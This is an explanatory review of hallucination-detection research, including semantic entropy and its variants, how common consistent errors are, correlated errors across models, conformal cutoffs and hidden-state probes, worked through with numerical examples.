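Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a broader test in *Nature* the following year. They used six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, the reading test SQuAD, the biomedical set BioASQ and the arithmetic set SVAMP. For every question they drew one further answer at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 marked it against a reference answer. They then checked whether high entropy predicted that the answer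 would be marked wrong.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790. The researchers compared this with three other methods:

- Naive entropy, which skips the grouping and treats every wording as a separate answer, scored 0.691.
- P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true, scored 0.698. Its prompt could include up to 20 examples that were already marked.
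- Embedding regression, which trains a classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal state, scored 0.687.

Grouping answers by meaning accounts for the gap of about 0.1 between naive and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may become more competitive in very capable models. The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

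They describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers included consistent errors, which it isn't designed to catch. That is a fair account of the method, but readers want to know about errors of every kind, so 0.79 is the relevant figure for them. This figure may not hold for current models. Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary, which are the ones semantic entropy can detect, become much rarer in larger models.

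### Splitting a biography into claims

Two biographies of the same person sampled from a model can differ without disagreeing, since one may discuss family and the other career. Comparing whole biographies therefore doesn't show which claims are doubtful, so Farquhar and colleagues tested each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere, and split the text into 150 claims. Human checkers found 45 of them false.

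For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. The researchers computed the discrete entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. For the claim that Orlik took up her chair in 1927, one question might be "When did Orlik become a professor?" If the new answers are 1927, 1931 and 1934, then 1927 appears twice when the original claim is included, and the entropy is 1.04 out of a possible 1.39. A question about what Orlik taught would not test the date, and the researchers identify badly aimed questions as the main source of errors.

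GPT-4 often declined to answer, which the other models rarely did. If more than half of the answers contained words like "unknown" or "not available", the program assigned the maximum uncertainty. Without this rule, three identical refusals would have counted as strong agreement.

The method was better at ranking true claims above false ones than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. When the researchers discarded the most suspicious claims, the method also left the most accurate set until about 20% were gone. After that, P(True) did slightly better.

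For these short answers, the program used a looser rule, grouping two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This puts "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it can make the result depend on the order of the answers. For example, "in the 1920s" matches both 1927 and 1929, which contradict each other. If the program compares each new answer only with the first one in each group, these three answers form one group when "in the 1920s" comes first and two groups when it comes last.

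*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a way to score claims without writing questions. A program compares the claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. It then computes the entropy of the three groups.

This can give the wrong ranking, because entropy measures how evenly the answers are divided, not whether most of them support the claim. Of the ten answers about Orlik, five support 1927 and five contradict it, so the entropy is 0.69. Only one supports 1934 and nine contradict it, but the entropy is lower, at 0.33. If every sample contradicted a claim, the entropy would be 0, just as it would be if every sample supported it. SelfCheckGPT's average avoids this, giving 0.5 for 1927 and 0.9 for 1934.

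### Grouping by embedding

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, group answers using embeddings instead of an entailment model. They embed each answer together with its question. Their program chooses a few of the answers as centers and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. It tries different numbers of groups, rejects any arrangement that includes a loose group, and favors tight groups that are far apart. The entropy calculation then proceeds as before. A person can read the central answer of each group to see what the program identified as the model's competing answers.

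They tested four models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon Instruct, two versions of Llama 2, and Gemma) on the same five question sets as the 2024 study. The new method had the best AUROC or tied for it in 15 of the 20 combinations, but the margins were small. For Falcon and the basic version of Llama 2, it beat standard semantic entropy by 0.004 on average, and the two methods never differed by more than 0.017, which is less than the reported spreads of 0.02 to 0.04.

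The comparison also slightly favored the new method, because the researchers tuned two of its cutoffs on labeled answers for each combination, while standard semantic entropy uses no labels. The results are better evidence for the researchers' modest conclusion, that embeddings can replace the entailment model with little loss of accuracy, than for any claim of improvement.

The procedure puts all the answers in one group only if their embeddings are virtually identical, and otherwise looks for at least two groups. If nine answers were "1669" and one was "it was 1669", the entropy would be at least 0.33 (assuming equal probabilities) instead of 0. This probably matters little for the one- or two-word answers the researchers tested, but it could matter a lot for full sentences.

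A generous cutoff carries the opposite risk. Sentences that differ only in a year have very similar embeddings, so the cutoff would merge them and the disagreement about Orlik would disappear.

Embeddings can also group answers in different languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, used them to compute semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also tested a version of SelfCheckGPT that counts words, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German but gave wrong answers in Hindi and Bengali.

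The models were much less accurate in languages with less training text, but the drop in the detectors' performance was often several times smaller. So agreement can remain informative even in a language where a model is often wrong. The classifier did better than both sampling-based methods.

### Answers that differ but don't conflict

Standard semantic entropy treats "in the 1920s" and "1927" as competing answers, just like "1927" and "1931". *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tells these cases apart by using the entailment model to detect one-way entailment and contradiction as well as equivalence. If one answer entails another but not the reverse, the method adds the vaguer answer's probability to that of the more specific one. It then computes the entropy over the most specific answers and increases it if those answers contradict one another.

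Suppose four of ten answers give the 1920s as the date Orlik took up the chair, and six give 1927. Semantic entropy is 0.67. The new method adds the four vague answers to the six specific ones, so 1927 gets all the probability and the score is 0. Now suppose four answers give the 1920s, three give 1927 and three give 1929. Semantic entropy is 1.09. The new method adds the vague answers' 0.4 to each specific year's 0.3, then rescales both totals from 0.7 to 0.5, which gives an entropy of 0.69. It doubles this to 1.39 because the two years contradict each other.

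The method can also make a specific claim look better supported than it is. If nine answers gave "in the 1920s" and only one gave 1927, the score would again be 0. The nine vague answers are consistent with 1927 but don't support it, and a model that gives only the decade nine times out of ten may not have learned the year.

Dong and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, on four question sets. Their method had the best average rank and was best outright in about half of the 96 combinations of model, question set and measure. It improved AUROC over semantic entropy by up to 0.071, and the gains tended to be larger where more questions had answers that entailed one another. The entailment model was fairly reliable, but its contradiction labels were symmetric only 92.8% of the time, although two answers that contradict each other should get that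 label in either order.

Both research groups reported results for standard semantic entropy on Falcon-7B-Instruct. In the table of AUROCs below, the first two columns of figures are from Raveendran and colleagues, and the last two are from Dong and colleagues.

| Question set | Semantic entropy | Embedding groups | Semantic entropy | Logical relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
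| SQuAD | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.714 |
| Natural Questions | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.681 | 0.752 |
| BioASQ | 0.831 | 0.834 | 0.678 | 0.726 |

On BioASQ, the two groups' scores for semantic entropy differ by 0.153, more than twice the largest gain either group reports for its own method. The choice of questions, prompts or marking can evidently affect scores more than the choice of method. A variant's score is therefore informative only when compared with the standard method's score from the same experiment.

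In another variant, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) changes the entropy formula to −ln Σ p², where Σ p² is the chance that two random answers fall in the same group. For groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1 answers, this chance is 0.36 and the score is 1.02. Vipulanandan and colleagues also use mathematics from quantum physics to estimate how sensitive each answer's probability is to small disturbances, and they adjust the unstable probabilities. Across 116 experiments on eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they report consistent gains over earlier methods, including on models compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

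### Choosing a cutoff

A system that uses a score to decide whether to show an answer also needs a cutoff. Conformal prediction sets the cutoff using questions whose answers are already known. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) applies it to a version of semantic entropy. The user picks a tolerance, α, and the program sets the cutoff so that, of the known questions the model got right, a share 1 − α score below it. The system then answers new questions that score below the cutoff and declines the rest.

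According to the paper's abstract, the error rate among accepted answers will stay within the user's tolerance, α. But the theorem guarantees only that the system will accept at least 1 − α of the *correct* answers, provided that the new questions resemble the known ones. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the tolerance is 10%. The system will accept about 540 of the right answers. The guarantee holds whether it also accepts 40 wrong answers, for an error rate of 7%, or 200, for an error rate of 27%. Bounding the error rate itself would require counting the wrong answers below each possible cutoff and allowing a margin for chance.

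In Karimi and colleagues' tests, the error rates among accepted answers stayed within the tolerance, at 4.4%, 8.8% and 17.8% for tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. However, they report that the system accepted more answers as the tolerance rose, from 55% to 76% and then 89%. Under the published rule, a higher tolerance lowers the cutoff, so the system should have accepted fewer. The experiments may have used a different rule from the published one.

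The score also differs from standard semantic entropy. Each answer belongs partly to every group, depending on how similar their embeddings are, and the program raises the score when the groups look loose or small. In the researchers' example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney nine times and Canberra once. They assign the two groups weights of 0.87 and 0.13, for a score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjustment raises this to 0.62, just above the cutoff of 0.58, so the system declines to answer.

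The published formula would produce those weights only if the embeddings for Sydney and Canberra pointed in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.92 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). With a more ordinary similarity of 0.5, the weights would be 0.56 and 0.44 and the score would be 0.99, even before the adjustment. An even split would score 1, so the formula barely distinguishes one dissenting answer from five. If all ten answers were Sydney, the score would be 0, and the adjustment could not raise it.

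Karimi and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 with Mistral-7B on five question sets, against 0.69 to 0.75 for the original 2023 version of semantic entropy. These gains are much larger than those of the other variants. But the researchers marked an answer correct if its embedding was close enough to that of the reference answer, and sentences that name different cities or years can have similar embeddings. A test with more careful marking would be needed to show how much of the gain is real.

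### The cost of asking again

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. They consider this acceptable for many uses, and point out that having a model write out its reasoning often takes about as much. Long texts require much more. The biographies averaged about seven claims each, and with six questions per claim and three answers per question, GPT-4 generated nearly 130 extra answers for each biography.

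Comparing the answers takes further computation. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the program runs 18 entailment checks, two for each of nine pairs. If they all differ, it may need 90. The method based on logical relations always needs 90 for ten answers because it checks every pair in both directions. Embedding the answers takes only ten runs of a small model and some quick arithmetic.

The discrete version, which counts answers instead of using their probabilities, seems to keep most of the signal. Raveendran and colleagues tested it on ten pairings of a model (Falcon or the basic Llama 2) with a question set. It was always within 0.013 of the full version and on average only 0.002 worse. Hiding a model's probabilities therefore does little to stop outsiders from measuring agreement. The embedding method as published uses those probabilities, though one could presumably count answers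 there too. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, also uses the version that needs probabilities, but with a different entailment model.

Drawing fewer samples saves the most computation. Farquhar and colleagues say about five are plenty, but a small sample can miss a minority answer. If a model answers 1927 with a probability of 80% and 1931 with a probability of 20%, all five samples will be 1927 about a third of the time, giving an entropy of 0. With ten samples, this happens about 11% of the time. Five samples may still be enough to rank many questions by average risk, but five matching answers are weak evidence that the model has only one answer to a particular question.

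A classifier that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal activations would remove the need to generate extra answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such classifiers as the next step after SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy.

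## What agreement does and does not show

Someone who believes an answer because the model keeps repeating it is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. If a model's sampled answers agree, the model gives most of its probability to that answer.
2. If a model gives most of its probability to an answer, its training text mostly gave that answer.
3. If the training text mostly gave an answer, good evidence supports it.

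If all three are true, a claim on which the samples agree is supported. All three are true for the date of 1669 in the Newton example. For other claims, the first is fairly safe to assume, but the other two can be false without any visible sign.

### Ten samples from one set of weights

Premise 1 is mostly arithmetic. If an answer had a probability of 74%, ten samples would all give it only about 5% of the time, so ten matching samples are good evidence that its probability is higher than that. But that probability applies only to the exact prompt used. Ding (2026) asked two models 48 graduate-level science questions 50 times each, then shuffled the four answer options and asked again (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*). GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every ordering for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Some of the agreement within a single ordering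 therefore came from an option's place in the list.

More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's probability but add no evidence about the world. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this on 529 Fermi problems, which are questions about quantities that one can only estimate roughly. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and the answer's deviation from the model's average answer. If the true quantity is 100,000 and a model's answers scatter around 1,000, averaging more of them brings the result closer to 1,000 and leaves the shared error in place.

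Across 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the shared part of the error accounted for a median of 91% of its variance. If ρ is that share, N samples are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten samples are worth 1.09 and thirty are worth 1.10. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas it would have fallen by 74–79% if the errors on each question had tended to cancel out. These models are fairly small and the questions are unusual, but the reasoning applies to any model because repeated samples all come from the same weights. They can show whether an answer is stable, but they aren't independent sources.

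### Training that narrows the answers

According to Premise 2, a model's settled answer comes from its training text, but post-training can settle an answer without adding any evidence. Developers often train a model to produce responses that people prefer, as measured by a score called a reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a model can maximize its expected reward by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Suppose the reward is 0.8 for a reply that dates Orlik's appointment to 1927 and 0.7 for one that gives 1931, perhaps because of the phrasing. A model that divides its replies equally between the two averages 0.75, and one that always gives 1927 averages 0.8. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which preserves some of the variety.

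In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The pretrained version gave ten answers that all had the same meaning on 1.0% of the questions, and the version trained to follow instructions did so on 28.5%. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Liu's program grouped answers by shared words, and a pretrained model may vary its wording more. The effect also depends on the training recipe, since the figures for other instruction-trained models ranged from 0.5% to 5.5%.

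In Liu's main test, 40% of 790 questions produced a single group of answers. Raising the temperature to 1.5 only reduced this to 38%. Semantic entropy is zero for all these questions, so it can't rank the right answers above the wrong ones.

A model can also consistently give a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one, so agreement doesn't always show what the model has learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports such high-certainty errors across several models and question sets.

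### Repeated falsehoods and old facts

Premise 3 can fail even when the training text mostly gave the answer. Many people repeat the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and copies of one source add no evidence. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic data to see how confident errors form. These errors became a bigger problem when more of the data was wrong and when the wrong statements agreed with one another.

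Good evidence can also go out of date. The model that gave Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics would probably give it in every sample, because its training text ended before the Paris games. The samples would not reveal the error, since the sources were correct when written.

Tan and colleagues suggest two possible causes, misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training, but they do not settle the question. How much each cause contributes is unknown.

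### How common consistent errors are

Estimates of the share of errors that are consistent vary widely, partly because researchers define consistency differently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts only errors that were identical in all ten samples. Xu and colleagues count an error if its agreement exceeds the model's average agreement on questions it answers correctly. Ding uses a cutoff of 80% agreement. The last two rows of the table are calculated from Ding's published percentages.

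| Model | Questions | Test for a consistent error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD | Ten identical answers | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | Above average for correct answers | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA | Above average for correct answers | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA Diamond | At least 80% agreement | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPQA Diamond | At least 80% agreement | 75% |

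The two rows from TriviaQA are the easiest to compare. The smaller Llama model was wrong on 28.8% of the questions and the larger one on 17.4%, but high-agreement errors rose from 5.8% of all questions in the smaller model to 9.2% in the larger. The larger model was wrong less often because it made far fewer of the errors that vary. Xu and colleagues found a smaller change between two Qwen models, where high-agreement errors fell from 12.8% of all questions to 10.4%.

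The GPQA figures are probably too high for ordinary questions. GPQA questions are very hard and have only four options, which makes repetition more likely, and the Claude figure is based on 20 errors. Some answer keys are also wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it covers missed the same 160 questions in a large multiple-choice test, and that they sometimes agreed because the question was flawed. None of the measurements covers the newest models. Still, a user of a strong model should expect it to repeat a substantial share of its errors when asked the same question repeatedly.

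Semantic entropy does not catch consistent errors. Tan and colleagues tested it on sets that each mixed correct answers with one kind of error. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 when they were consistent. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have a little. For example, if 40% of the correct answers varied and none of the errors did, the AUROC would be 0.30.

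Farquhar and colleagues, who invented the method, had already written that it does not help when a model's outputs are "systematically bad". Farquhar said this more bluntly in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Errors in long answers may also be harder to detect when they follow other errors. In tests of four Qwen models, *Reliability Scales Inversely* found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in the run. If a model invents Orlik's years in Vienna and then names a teacher there, the claim about the teacher would tend to look more reliable than the claim about the move. Part of this drop may come from the scoring. If none of the other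 answers mentions Vienna, none of them entails or contradicts the claim, so they all fall into one group and the entropy is zero.

### Different answers that are all correct

Samples can also disagree when every answer is correct. Suppose a user asks a model to name a Lucasian Professor of Mathematics, and ten samples give Isaac Newton three times, Stephen Hawking three times, and Paul Dirac and Charles Babbage twice each. All four held the chair, as any reference work confirms. The semantic entropy is 1.37, higher than the 1.17 for the ten conflicting answers about Orlik. The score correctly reflects that the answers differ, but they differ because the question has many correct answers.

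The method of Dong and colleagues, which uses logical relations between answers, only partly solves this. "Newton" doesn't entail "Hawking", so the four names stay separate and the entropy remains 1.37. The names don't contradict each other either, since all four people can have held the chair at different times, so the method adds no penalty. The four years given for Orlik do contradict each other, so the method doubles that question's score to 2.34. The program now ranks the two questions in the right order.

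The four correct names still look more doubtful than some real conflicts. If eight samples gave 1927 and two gave 1931, the entropy would be 0.50, or only 1.00 after doubling for the contradiction. The method also depends on the entailment model labelling the names as compatible. Most questions have one answer, so the model might well label "Newton" and "Hawking" as contradictory, which would double their score too.

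A simpler remedy is to ask a different question. Once the model has answered "Paul Dirac", a program can ask which chair Dirac held at Cambridge. That question has one answer, so disagreement among the model's responses would be informative. Farquhar and colleagues did much the same when they wrote new questions for each claim in a biography.

### Asking other models

A different model has different weights, so it might provide independent evidence that more samples from the same model cannot. How much it adds depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. The table compares three possible cases for three models that answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are each wrong on 200.

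| Errors | All three agree | Agree and wrong | Error rate when all agree | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 520 | 8 | 1.5% | 896 |
| Half shared | 733 | 101 | 13.8% | 869 |
| All shared | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 800 |

The first and last rows match the earlier example of three newspapers that either report independently or copy one another. In the middle row, every model gets the same 100 questions wrong and makes its other 100 errors independently. A unanimous answer is then nine times as likely to be wrong as when all errors are independent. The accuracy of the majority vote falls much less, so voting can improve accuracy even when unanimity is a poor guarantee that an answer is correct.

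Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

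Random choice understates how often models would pick the same wrong answer by chance, because some wrong options tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. Among 38 models, pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce. They also measured how similar each pair was by compressing the models' writing on unrelated subjects to find shared patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error averaged 0.17 for the most similar fifth or so of pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore reduces shared error but does not make the models independent.

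Voting may not beat the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which one. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

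Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging figure. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because they looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas this figure also covers the many that Llama may have got right. The answers were also free text, which can be wrong in far more ways than a choice from a short list. It is therefore worth asking a second model from another company a question like the one about Orlik's year. If the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and if they agree, the reader has still learned something, though less than from checking a second archive.

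Asking the same model in another language is a limited check on its answer. In *FirmCORe* (2026), a test about possible collaborations between companies, three recent Qwen models gave the same wrong answer in Chinese and English for 21.5–26.2% of company pairs.

### What the defenders claim

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that most of these objections are to a claim nobody made. Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect confabulations, and they said that errors learned from bad data have a different mechanism and need separate treatment. Their method needs no labeled answers or outside documents. It also outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle have learned to detect both confabulations and consistent errors. They took this as a sign that confabulations were a principal category of error.

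A filter can be useful even if it misses an entire class of errors. Ding found that agreement was positively related to correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement also helped save computation, since a program that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples and made no more errors.

This is a good defence of the method, but the benefit shrinks as consistent errors make up a larger share of the total. Suppose a weaker model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, 60 of them consistently, and a stronger one gets 170 wrong, 90 of them consistently. These are roughly the proportions Xu and colleagues found for the two Llama models. If a filter removes five-sixths of the errors that vary, no consistent errors, and a tenth of the correct answers, the error rate among the remaining answers falls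 from 30% to 14% for the weaker model, but only from 17% to 12% for the stronger one.

The defence also does not cover software that accepts an answer because the samples agree. In Ding's main test, GPT-4.1's answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

### What to infer from high and low agreement

High agreement makes it unlikely that the model is picking an answer arbitrarily, at least for that wording of the question. How much it should raise a reader's confidence depends on how often the model's errors are unanimous. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its correct answers are unanimous 90% of the time. If 20% of its errors are also unanimous, a unanimous answer is right 95% of the time. If 70% are, a unanimous answer is right 84% of the time, only slightly above the model's overall 80%. A reader who doesn't know that share, which differs between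 models and subjects, can't turn agreement into a probability, and even a reader who does know it hasn't seen any evidence for the claim itself.

Low agreement is a good reason to check, and reading the samples is the easiest way to start. They may contain several correct answers, give the same answer at different levels of detail, or reflect two meanings of the question. If the answers conflict, at most one can be right, and the model's probability is spread too widely for any single sample to deserve much trust. But the conflict doesn't show that a particular answer is false or lacks support. For example, only three of the ten samples dated Orlik's appointment to 1931, the year given in the obituary.

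## What a model's internal states reveal

Sampling shows only what a model writes, but the computation behind the ten answers about Orlik might contain signs that 1931 was the best of them, or that the model had no year stored. Researchers look for such signs in a model's hidden states. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often thirty or more, and a hidden state is the list of numbers one layer computes for one token. Outsiders can read these numbers only in open models, so most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

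### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's hidden state. To build one, researchers ask the model thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the question or of the answer. They then train the probe, which sets a weight for each number in the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

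Real states have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, 2 and −1, and training had given the probe weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The total would be 1.5, and the probe would give the answer an 82% chance of being right. Neither training nor using the probe changes the language model.

A fair test of a probe uses new questions and hides the answer if the probe is supposed to predict it. Both conditions are easy to break by accident. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes an earlier probe that was meant to predict success on logic puzzles before the model gave its answer. An audit found that for 56% of the answers, the text the probe read already stated the correct conclusion.

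Even a properly tested probe may have learned only which questions are hard. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about famous people right and 10% of questions about obscure people, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detected only fame would have an AUROC of 0.90, but it would give every answer about Orlik the same low score, so it couldn't distinguish 1931 from 1927. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies that use hidden states to predict whether a model's reasoning will succeed don't control for difficulty, which probes can also detect in those states.

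Controls can remove most of the apparent benefit of probing a model's hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with predictions based only on features of the prompt, including the category of question. Using the hidden states raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points across all questions and lowered it by 2.5 points on the obscure ones, but both changes were within the noise.

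Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question is a stricter control because it holds difficulty equal. Kirin did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model, using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning from attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Across questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. But when one attempt at a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though in only 73 pairs, so it had learned something besides difficulty. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which suggests that much of the information was in the visible text.

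### Knowledge that the answers don't show

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) helped start a debate about whether a model's states can favor a correct answer while the model writes a wrong one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) defined this idea precisely. They collect many right and wrong answers to a question and score each one. A model's knowledge of the fact, under a given scoring method, is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states ranks more of these pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities. Both answers in a pair are for the same question, so a probe on the hidden states can't do better by recognising hard questions.

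One of their example questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored six answers, using Gemma 2 9B. The second method is to ask the model whether the answer is true and take the probability it gives to "True".

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
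| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe scored both right answers above all four wrong ones, but it gave each right answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. An editor who accepted only answers that scored above 0.5 would have rejected all six.

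The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model grade them. They kept every person and thing in the test out of the probe's training questions, so the probe couldn't have learned the facts from its training. The probe's score exceeded the best output-based score by 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, an average of 40%. These are relative gains, so 40% could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the gain was 12.5%.

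For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer by hand, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. A model can therefore answer wrongly in every sample while its hidden states still distinguish the right answer. But this is hard to exploit, because somebody has to supply the right answer before the probe can identify it. When the probe was used to select from the sampled answers alone, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Perfect selection would have reached 44.3%.

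The comparison also favors the probe over the output-based scores, because only the probe was trained on labeled answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested how much such training matters with GPT2-XL, an older model. After they trained the model itself on correct answers, its ordinary outputs beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two question sets and lost by 1.7 on a third. They also found that probes did better than the model's outputs before this training mainly because the probes were better calibrated when the answer was uncertain. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common in only one of the three sets.

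Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model is also visible in its output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, and the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" did so with an AUROC of 0.887. The gap always favored "yes" but tended to be larger for valid conclusions, so moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe was barely better than the gap, with an AUROC of 0.989 compared with 0.980.

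A shifted cutoff can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because a constant bias towards "yes" would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. It could explain results from other studies that compare a probe with a model's final answers and ignore the probabilities behind them. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the probe (AUROC 0.947 against 0.818). The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text.

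### Errors that output confidence misses

Probes most clearly outperform output probabilities when the error is already in the text. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some versions, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as one that was off by one or ten times too large. They compared a probe with six measures of output confidence, such as the entropy of the token probabilities. The table gives AUROCs.

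| Model | Probe detects the inserted error | Best output measure detects it | Probe predicts a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The last column covers only the problems with an inserted error. For these, the probe could not predict whether the error would spoil an answer that the model otherwise got right. A monitor built on this probe would correctly warn of an error in the working, but it would not indicate whether the final answer was wrong.

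The detection figures may partly reflect surface cues. Most of the probe's ability appeared after a single layer, which can hardly be enough to check a percentage calculation, so unusual digits or units probably helped. But these cues are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because probes trained on four types of error still detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91.

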